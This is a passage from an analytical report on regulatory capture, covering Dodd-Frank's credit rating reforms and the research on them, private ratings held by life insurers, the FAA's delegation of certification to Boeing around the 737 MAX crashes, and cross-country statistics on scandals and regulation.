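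One sensible objection was that a board might assign work to weak agencies, and another was that investors might take its choice as a government endorsement. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, mentions further SEC meetings in 2019 and 2020 on other ways of paying agencies, and defends the present model for its transparency and reliance on reputation. But Congress had asked for a decision between alternatives, and ten years later the SEC was still holding meetings about them.

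The other measure lasted about a day. Experts who contribute to an offering document, such as the auditor of the accounts in it, can be liable for false statements unless they took reasonable care. Dodd-Frank abolished an SEC rule that had exempted rating agencies from this liability. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required the documents for most offerings of asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities and bonds backed by car loans, to state the rating, so that market froze. The day after President Barack Obama signed the Act, SEC staff let issuers of these securities leave the ratings out, and a few months later they extended the permission indefinitely. Issuers of corporate bonds left ratings out of their documents, as Dimitrov and colleagues explain, so the new liability had little effect on those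 ratings either.

The agencies could do this because regulation had made their ratings indispensable. They only had to stop cooperating and did not need to persuade Congress to repeal anything. Lenders and borrowers suffered first.

The supervision that survived has found faults. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners had caught one large agency and five smaller ones not following their own rating methods. Four small agencies had also failed to keep their analysts separate from the staff who sold ratings. The SEC did not name them, so investors could not tell whose ratings to distrust. In January 2015 S&P settled SEC charges that in 2011 it had published one method for rating commercial mortgage securities and used a more lenient one. It paid the SEC $58 million and stopped rating the main type of these securities for a year. Only a year after Dodd-Frank, a leading agency was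 again loosening its standards in a way that suited issuers, but this time a regulator could punish it without waiting for a crash.

Most of the rating provisions remain in force, but much of the rest of Dodd-Frank was not implemented or was partly repealed, as *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes.

### Whether ratings became more accurate

Dimitrov and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how Dodd-Frank's penalties might affect credit rating agencies. Under what they call the disciplining hypothesis, agencies work harder and their ratings improve. Under the rival "reputation hypothesis", agencies protect themselves by rating every company more harshly, because they can be penalized for a high rating on a company that fails but not for a low rating on one that survives. Investors know this, so they give less weight to downgrades. Both hypotheses predict lower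 ratings, but they differ on whether those ratings are accurate and whether downgrades become more or less informative to investors.

The study covered 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of US non-financial companies between January 2006 and May 2012, divided at the passage of Dodd-Frank in July 2010. A statistical model predicted each rating from the company's profits, debts, size and the riskiness of its shares, and from whether the rating came after the Act. The coefficient for the later period was 0.171, which multiplies the odds of a lower rating by e^0.171, or 1.19. A company with the same finances therefore had 1.19 times the odds of a junk rating after the Act as before it.

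The lower ratings do not seem to have been better. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high after the Act. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02 percent before the Act and 0.65 percent after it, and the average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 percent. Reactions to bond upgrades did not change. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch was weak and Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect; there, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. These results fit the reputation hypothesis.

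The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, because the economy was recovering. Without them, ratings rose after the Act and the share of false warnings fell from 45 to 39 percent. Dimitrov and colleagues checked other explanations and found no comparable change around the 2001 recession in the industries where Fitch was weak. "False warning" is also a harsh term for a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, since most junk bonds don't, but the finding held when they allowed two years for a default and looked only at lower grades.

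A more serious limitation is that no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating. Congress most wanted to prevent such defaults, but a sample without any cannot show whether the Act made them rarer. The study also left out banks and structured products, where the worst rating failures of the crisis had occurred. It is therefore good evidence that penalties made corporate ratings more defensive, but provides little evidence on whether they would prevent another crisis like the one in 2008.

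*The Game Changer* (2021) did find an improvement in issuers' behaviour after Dodd-Frank. When Moody's and S&P disagree about whether a bond is investment grade, a third rating, usually from Fitch, can settle the matter in the issuer's favour. After the act, fewer companies near the boundary bought a third rating, and investors took less notice of those that did. Companies therefore had less use for this way of shopping for a grade, but the finding does not show that grades became more accurate.

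### How a good reputation can lead to bad ratings

After 2008 the agencies defended themselves much as economists had once defended Andersen, by arguing that no agency would ruin its name for a fee. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this defence with a formal model in *Rating the raters*. In the model, an agency rates a series of complex products and earns its fee only if it gives a good rating. A committed agency always rates honestly, while an opportunistic one does whatever earns it the most over time, which can include rating honestly. Investors cannot tell which type an agency is, so they judge it by its record. Its reputation, q, is the probability they assign to its being committed.

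A simplified version is enough to follow the steps. Suppose that the agency can always recognize a bad product, that good products repay and bad ones fail, and that a share g of all products are good. An opportunistic agency passes a bad product with probability x. Investors then expect the following share of highly rated products to repay:

g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − q)x)

An agency with a middling reputation can build it up by turning bad products down. Each refusal costs a fee, but a committed agency always refuses and an opportunistic one only sometimes does, so investors trust the agency more afterwards:

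new q = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − x))

If q starts at 0.5 and investors think an opportunistic agency would pass half the bad products, one refusal raises q to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.8.

Once q is high, another refusal adds little to the agency's reputation, while a good rating sells for nearly its full price. If 80 percent of products are good and q is 0.9, investors will expect about 98 percent of highly rated products to repay, even knowing that an opportunistic agency would pass everything. Mathis and colleagues show that when complex products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency with a good enough reputation inflates every time. Concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if enough of its income comes from other business, which it would lose along with its reputation.

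Eventually one of the products it passed fails. A committed agency would never have passed it, so q drops to zero and investors stop relying on the ratings. The cycle can begin again only if the agency's type can change, perhaps because new managers arrive. Investors then give it a small chance of being honest, it refuses bad products until they trust it, and inflating ratings becomes profitable again. Each crisis improves the agency's behaviour for a while but leaves its incentives unchanged, so crises recur unless someone outside changes how the agency is paid. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which the exchange or other platform where a security trades would choose and pay the agency. This resembles the board that the Senate voted for.

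The rise in Moody's income from structured products fits the model well. But the model treats bad ratings as deliberate, whereas the agencies partly fooled themselves with poor forecasts of house prices. The model also implies that investors should have abandoned the agencies after 2008, and they did not. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* makes a similar prediction about timing for different reasons. In a boom, fees are high, few borrowers default, and banks hire away the best analysts, so an agency has less to gain from being careful just when bad loans are building up.

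Cole and Cooley give a different explanation in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation is enough to keep ratings sound even when issuers pay, and regulators cause a worse distortion by tying capital requirements to ratings. This would explain why the agencies kept their customers after 2008. It also suggests that moving payment from issuers to investors might not help if the investors need high ratings to satisfy a regulator. The experience of American life insurers has since provided a rough test of this idea.

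### Private ratings for life insurers

Dodd-Frank required federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings. But states regulate insurance, and their rules still set the capital a life insurer must hold against a bond largely by the bond's rating. Insurers increasingly use private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the paying client. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, puts life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt at $478 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of their general investments, after a tenfold increase.

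The growth followed a reform. State regulators used to sort bonds into six classes, so an insurer held the same capital against an A− bond as against a AAA one. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' rules, proposed a finer scale of 20 steps, which took effect in 2021. Insurers that held many of the riskiest bonds in each class faced higher capital requirements. To reduce them, they could buy safer bonds or find higher ratings for risky ones. Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers facing the largest increases turned most to private ratings, which is hard to explain if the purpose was confidentiality.

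From 2020 to 2025, privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The gap was about half a percentage point, equivalent to inflating the rating by one notch. Among investment-grade bonds it was 1.3 points, or three notches. Insurers also earned 1.26 percentage points more interest on the privately rated bonds, but Drexler and Polacek warn against attributing all of that to hidden default risk, since these bonds are much harder to sell.

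The investor paid for these ratings. Jiang and colleagues had found that grades were stricter when investors paid, but those investors wanted to know the risk. An insurer that needs a high grade to reduce its capital requirement wants much the same thing as an issuer. Independence from the issuer is therefore too narrow a goal, because a rating's reliability depends on whether the payer gains from accuracy.

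Other research suggests the same. Institutional Investor reports that a Columbia Business School study found privately rated bonds twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds of the same grade, yet less likely to be downgraded. It also cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three big agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000. KBRA, an agency that sells private ratings itself, disputed the Columbia study's methods and interpretation in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*.

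The insurance regulators have had trouble acting on their findings about private ratings. NAIC staff compared their own grades for 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. Small agencies' ratings were about three notches higher on average and large agencies' about two, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, and 17 securities moved from junk to investment grade. The NAIC retracted the report after the industry objected and has not published a new version, according to The Royal Gazette. Insurers must now give the NAIC the reasoning behind each private rating. The NAIC also adopted a power to challenge ratings it finds unreasonable, due to start in January 2026, but KBRA reports a delay.

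The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, also noted the problem in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit*, published in May 2026. According to the summary in Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous*, smaller agencies have gained ground in private ratings amid reports of inflated grades.

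The SEC has been stricter, at least with Egan-Jones, which now calls itself a market leader in private ratings. In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for so many ratings that its fees would exceed 10 percent of the agency's revenue, the SEC's limit for a single client. Egan-Jones applied for an exemption. The SEC had granted smaller agencies such exemptions before, to help them compete with the big three, but in March the SEC (2026) refused this one. It noted that Egan-Jones had settled a case over the same rule in 2022, and argued that undue influence is more likely when ratings are private, because outsiders cannot criticize a rating they never see.

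Egan-Jones had also applied to rate asset-backed and government securities again, after losing its registration for both in 2013. In a separate order, the SEC questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity, and on August 12 the SEC denied the application. Egan-Jones expects to resolve the SEC's concerns. In the meantime, it keeps its registration for corporate debt and its recognition by the NAIC, so insurers can continue using its private ratings of companies to set their capital.

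## Aviation: delegation to Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every civil aircraft built in the United States, but it authorizes employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. Auditors and rating agencies, by contrast, are at least separate companies from the ones they judge. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's employees when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then took back some of the checking, and in July 2026 it decided to let Boeing do that work again.

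### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

The FAA gives two main kinds of approval. A type certificate approves a design after the manufacturer has shown through analysis and tests that it meets the safety rules. An airworthiness certificate, given at the end of the production line, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing has had serious design failures, which affect every aircraft of a type, and serious manufacturing failures, which can make a single aircraft dangerous even if its design is sound.

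The FAA can delegate work on both certificates. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it has done so for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA delegates because it has far too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner, and because the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. Company staff were meant to handle low-risk, well-understood items so that the FAA could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. In practice, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

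### From ValuJet to the law of October 2018

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe, which created a conflict of interest. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had wrongly shipped oxygen generators in the cargo hold, which had no smoke detector or extinguisher. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended both for such holds years earlier, but the FAA had refused because of the cost.

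That October, Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the agency's highest priority. The change was modest. The negotiators of the final text wrote that they did not intend to alter the FAA's organization or functions and mainly wanted to address a public perception of conflict. By law, the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Congress also did not change delegation, which over the next two decades tied the agency much more closely to the industry than its old mission statement had.

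Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees. Many worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a whole company, and the company appoints and manages its own authorized representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. It chose them, paid them and controlled their careers, and they communicated with the FAA's experts through its managers, partly to spare the experts too many questions. The representatives therefore lacked independence in selection, pay, career and access. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

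An international team that reviewed the MAX's certification counted 45 FAA employees in the office overseeing Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing surveyed its representatives that month, and 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", while 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

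People with the power to act had several warnings before the crashes. In January 2013 regulators grounded the 787, another Boeing aircraft developed under the ODA system, after battery fires that killed nobody. The FAA still went on delegating more. At the end of 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, some of which involved representatives who had argued for Boeing's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. The settlement barred the two most senior managers of the ODA unit from advocating for the company. Also in 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegation, and that its reviews often caught paperwork errors instead of dangerous faults.

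The clearest warning came from three unions representing FAA employees. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, they objected to a reorganization that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They wrote that it was contrary to human nature to expect a company under heavy financial pressure always to make the right finding about itself, and that large numbers of unsafe aircraft would probably be carrying passengers before anyone found the fault.

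The excellent safety record of US airlines, which had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, weakened the unions' case. Manufacturers complained of delays and lobbied for more delegation. The FAA Reauthorization Act, signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash, gave them much of what they wanted. It required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The FAA would therefore need evidence of a problem before it could take work back, and the company's own staff would produce most of that evidence. The act also required a new office to oversee the ODA system and an expert panel to review it.

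### How MCAS passed certification

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and it needed only an amended type certificate. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor on the side of the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

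Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It was racing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. But Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS.

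By then Boeing had evidence that an MCAS malfunction could be deadly. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found that four authorized representatives knew of the test, but it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

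In March 2016 Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful. The original design activated only when the sensor reading was high and the aircraft was in a hard manoeuvre, and it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. The new version no longer required a hard manoeuvre at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

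Two of the concerns that the authorized representatives raised were directly related to the cause of the crashes. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into the second concern, found "No real requirement violation", and made small adjustments. Nobody passed it on to the FAA. The agency had originally planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated that review too. It certified the MAX on March 8, 2017.

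The representatives' technical judgement was therefore quite good. Their findings reached Boeing's managers but went no further, and this often broke no rule because representatives were not required to report such findings to the FAA. A reporting channel can fail in this way even when the people reporting through it are competent and honest.

Boeing also had some influence at the top of the FAA. According to the House committee, managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Democratic staff wrote the committee's harsh report, but the inspector general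 and the international reviewers supported its main points about delegation. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

### Why one crash was not enough

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

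The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 that told pilots how to respond to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. It then estimated the remaining risk, finishing the analysis on December 3, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault, assuming 4,800 aircraft and a life of about 45 years (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The public did not see this estimate until a House hearing a year later, on December 11, 2019 (Roll Call, 2019).

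At that hearing, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the projection. He knew of no other certified airliner with one so bad. According to Aerospace America, Steve Dickson, who had become head of the FAA after the crashes, replied that the agency had thought its directive to pilots would be enough while Boeing prepared a permanent fix.

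A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years accumulates 216,000 aircraft-years, so the projection amounts to one fatal accident in about 14,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying that winter, and in three months they would accumulate about 100 aircraft-years. At the projected rate, the chance of another crash in those months was about 1 percent, even allowing for the years the fleet would take to reach full size. An official could therefore find the estimated risk appalling over the long run but tolerable for a few months. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, with a small fleet, which suggested that the real rate was much higher.

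On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, as the directive advised, but could not move it back by hand at the speed they were flying, and they turned the power on again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

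The Lion Air crash was an obvious failure, but it had several plausible explanations. The airline had a poor safety record, its mechanics had just replaced the sensor, and the previous crew had landed safely. Boeing, which knew more about MCAS than anyone, had an interest in explanations that involved the airline and its pilots. The second crash made those explanations hard to sustain, because it involved an airline with a much better reputation and an aircraft with no known faults. The WorldCom scandal had played a similar role in auditing reform after Enron. The first of the five conditions for the optimistic argument is that a failure be visible from outside the captured channel. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because outsiders also have to be able to tell what caused the failure.

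### What the 2020 act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Several of its provisions match particular failures in the story of MCAS:

- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system can fail.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.
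- The FAA approves new members of a design company's ODA unit individually, and gives them advisers at the agency. The company may not stop them from talking to the FAA, and a supervisor who harasses them or interferes with their work breaks the law.
- The FAA may not base its senior managers' bonuses on meeting certification deadlines.

The act also extended whistleblower protections. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat the MAX as a warning for AI companies that want to certify themselves. They point out that these reforms came too late to prevent the deaths or a loss of trust in Boeing and the FAA.

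Of the four parts of independence, the act greatly improved access and somewhat improved selection. Boeing still pays the members of the ODA unit and controls their promotions. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against its members through salaries and layoff rankings.

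Congress loosened one part of the act within two years. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings matters most. The FAA had excused the MAX from this requirement during the original certification, partly because of the expense. When Boeing missed the deadline for two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, Congress exempted them. Boeing had argued, reasonably, that pilots who moved between MAX versions with different cockpits would be more likely to make mistakes. In exchange, Congress required two improvements across the whole MAX fleet, including an extra check on the sensors that had given MCAS false readings.

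### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. None of the 177 people on board died. NTSB investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody checked that the bolts were in place.

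This was a production failure, whereas the 2020 act mainly addressed design. The NTSB blamed Boeing for poorly training, guiding and supervising its factory workers, and faulted the FAA for not making Boeing address repeated problems with how it removed parts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on auditing paperwork, much the same criticism the inspector general had made nine years earlier.

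Taking authority away from Boeing had not prevented the door plug failure either. Boeing had already lost its power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) gives the impression that it lost this power because of the door plug. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, the FAA kept the job and reviewed each new aircraft in person, so a government inspector, not a Boeing employee, would have cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft a few months before the accident. Interior panelling covered the place where the bolts should have been, and even an independent inspector at the end of the line could not see behind it.

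Boeing's representatives still faced pressure. The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the door-plug accident (Fortune, 2025). One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, after the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If true, this is the conduct the 2020 act had prohibited. But it seems that the unit member gave the right answer and that the FAA found out, neither of which happened with MCAS.

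The FAA grounded most aircraft of that version the day after the accident and soon capped production of the MAX at 38 a month, which cost Boeing far more than the proposed fines would. It had let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people. The optimistic argument depends on warning shots that prompt regulators to act. This accident did, but it came after 346 deaths had made the FAA and the public much less patient with Boeing.

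### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's general ODA authority for three years from June 2025. Boeing had never lost that authority entirely, so its employees had kept doing certification work on designs. On September 29, about two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA also began to return the authority to issue final certificates. For some MAX and 787 aircraft, Boeing's ODA unit and government inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks.

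Alternating weeks make a fairly good experiment because both groups judged aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a difference in their findings would probably reflect a difference in how strictly each group inspected. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) described the findings as comparable. On July 17, 2026, it announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthiness* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA raised the limit on MAX production in steps from 38 to 47 a month over roughly the same period.

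There is a good case for calling this tested trust. Boeing went without the authority for almost seven years on the MAX and four on the 787, and got it back in stages that the FAA could have reversed. The FAA plans to continue its inspections and audits, and to move its inspectors' time from the last stage of production to earlier ones. The door plug case suggests inspectors are more useful there, since one on the factory floor might have noticed an open plug with no paperwork, while the inspector at the end had no chance to. If so, the FAA probably loses little by giving up the final check. Manufacturers also have much to lose from crashes, and Brundage and colleagues think this overlap between the industry's interests and the public's helps explain aviation's good safety record.

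One reason to call it renewed dependence is that the comparison was limited. The FAA's announcement gives no counts of aircraft or defects and does not define "comparable", so outsiders cannot check the result. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that the company's authority depended on the outcome, so they had more reason to be careful during those eight months than they will from now on. KPMG's repaired audit files are an extreme example of work improving because people knew it would be examined.

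Agreement between two inspectors also shows only that they see the same things, and the FAA's own inspectors had missed the bolts. Nor could the trial reveal much about rare failures. Suppose that Boeing's unit passed 200 aircraft in its weeks and that none had a serious hidden defect. If 1.5 percent of aircraft had such a defect, a clean run of 200 would still happen about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05

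The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that Boeing's unit is about as strict as the FAA on common defects while the FAA is watching. The FAA could keep that evidence current by continuing to certify a random sample of aircraft itself and publishing the results, which would take far fewer inspectors than certifying in alternate weeks did. Whether the rest of the decision makes flying safer depends on how the inspectors' time is used. They will have more aircraft to cover as production rises, and the FAA has struggled for years to staff its oversight of Boeing.

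*FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes the ODA unit as operating separately within Boeing, and the FAA calls it independent. Its members are better protected than the representatives who worked on MCAS. But the trial tested them only on the final certificates, for which they compare a finished aircraft with a design the FAA has already approved. Every MAX with the original MCAS software could have passed that comparison, because the software was part of the approved design.

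## Two centuries of scandals and regulation in the statistics

Three famous American cases are poor evidence of how often scandals lead to reform or how well the reforms work. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) addressed both questions for corporate finance by counting scandals and new rules in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. In its data, scandals tend to precede regulation, as in the three American cases. Regulation also tends to precede further scandals, which is harder to explain.

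### What counted as a scandal

Research assistants searched the archives of leading newspapers, such as the *Financial Times* from 1888 and *La Stampa* from 1867, for phrases like "accounting fraud" and "creative accounting". Portugal had no searchable archive for much of the period, so they skimmed the Friday editions of a Lisbon daily. The team also took cases from published histories and asked local experts to look for gaps. At least two people classified each event separately, then settled any disagreements.

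The study counted an event as an accounting scandal if it involved financial reporting, was legally or morally wrong by local standards, harmed people outside the company, and caused a public outcry. Events that met only the last three criteria, such as insider trading or bribery, went into a wider category of corporate scandals. The study excluded political scandals and general financial crises. It counted laws, accounting standards and written forms of self-regulation as regulation.

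The search found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations. Across all the countries, there were on average 4.2 scandals and 2.4 regulations a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 scandals and 14.7 regulations a year from 1970 to 2015. The year with the most scandals was 2002, with 82.

Part of this increase comes from growth in the sample. The data for 1800 cover only three countries, and the other 23 join over the next 132 years. The working paper of the same name, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), breaks the counts down by decade, so this can be corrected for. Scandals per country rose about fivefold, from one every four years to about 1.3 a year, and regulations per country rose about fourfold. Early newspaper archives are also thinner, and a single entry can cover hundreds of companies, as with Britain's Railway Mania of 1845.

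### Which comes first

Scandals and regulation both became more common as countries grew richer, so a simple correlation cannot show which tends to come first. Hail and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether adding the history of one series improves a forecast of another based on its own history. The test does not establish causation, because one variable can predict another without causing it.

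For each country and year, let S be the share of the previous three years that had at least one new scandal, and R the share that had at least one new regulation. The model is:

log-odds of a new scandal = a₁ + b₁S + c₁R + controls

log-odds of a new regulation = a₂ + b₂S + c₂R + controls

The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The controls in the main version are income per head, inflation and a constant for each country, so the model mostly compares each country with its own past. b₂ should be positive if scandals lead to regulation, and c₁ should be negative if regulation prevents scandals.

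All four coefficients came out positive. The working paper converts them into probabilities for an otherwise average country and year:

| Previous three years | Chance of a new scandal | Chance of a new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| No scandals | 16% | 16% |
| A scandal every year | 52% | 22% |
| No new regulation | 21% | 15% |
| New regulation every year | 35% | 31% |

Scandals lead to regulation, but this is the weakest of the four relationships. Three scandal-ridden years in a row raise the chance of a new rule in the next year by only about 6 percentage points. Earlier regulation predicts new regulation much better. Most scandals therefore don't lead to a new law, and Enron was unusual in helping to produce one as large as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

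The relationship is also fragile. It weakens after allowing for worldwide trends, and among pure accounting scandals and accounting rules it disappears after controlling for income and inflation. It appears in the decades after 1945 but not before, and in emerging markets but not in developed ones. It also disappears after 1970, which makes it harder to generalize from three recent American cases.

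The last result may have a technical explanation. After 1970, Britain had only six years without a scandal and Japan had eight, leaving few such years to compare with the rest. Yearly data also miss quick reactions. WorldCom's fraud and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act both date from 2002, so the model cannot detect that one led to the other. Hail and colleagues suggest that regulators may have become faster, but found no sign that the rules had become more effective.

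The second finding is more robust. Over the whole period, regulation predicts later scandals in every version of the main model, in both rich and emerging countries. Estimated separately for each country, the link is statistically significant in 15 of the 26. Only Finland has a negative coefficient, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The *Journal of Accounting Research* accepted the study's plan in advance, which makes it less likely that these results come from trying many models and keeping the best. But this relationship also disappears after 1970.

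### Why scandals might follow regulation

Hail and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the rules do not work well, either because nobody enforces them properly or because companies shift their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover. Before it collapsed in 2008, Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller by recording short-term borrowing as sales of securities, and its auditor confirmed that the accounting rules allowed this.

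A second explanation is that regulators need explicit rules before they can recognize and punish wrongdoing. American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a routine business expense until Congress banned them in 1977. The SEC brought 8 cases in the first ten years of the ban and more than 50 in the first twenty. Anyone counting scandals would see this new enforcement against an old practice as a rise in misconduct.

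Third, rules can backfire. A German law of 1861 required companies to report assets at their current value. Lawmakers reversed it after these valuations contributed to a stock market bubble and the crisis that followed in the early 1870s.

The optimistic argument depends heavily on which explanation is right. If new rules expose misconduct that was already there, a run of scandals after a reform is good news, because the feedback channel has started working again. If companies respond by moving their misconduct, each reform only changes where the next failure will occur. Hail and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the explanations apart with their data, and that all three may be true at once.

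The design records only whether a country had a new scandal in a given year, so a minor case counts as much as Enron, and a reform that made scandals smaller but not rarer would show no effect. It also does not distinguish later scandals that broke the new rules from those that got around them, which would be an obvious way to tell better detection from displacement. Even that distinction might not be enough, because some displaced conduct, like the research cuts that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is legal and rarely becomes a scandal.

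A common cause could also explain why scandals follow new regulation. For example, a stock market boom may prompt new rules while encouraging frauds that come to light in the crash. In a supplementary test, new regulation in Britain predicted later scandals in other countries. This suggests that forces common to several countries are involved, though some misconduct may instead have moved abroad.

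### Why reforms weaken

Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the cycle of crisis, reform and retreat the "regulatory sine curve". His explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. There are many investors, but each has a fairly small stake in how the law treats banks or auditors, so few organize. Financial firms are few, have a lot at stake and can afford to lobby every year, so in normal times they win most arguments about regulation.

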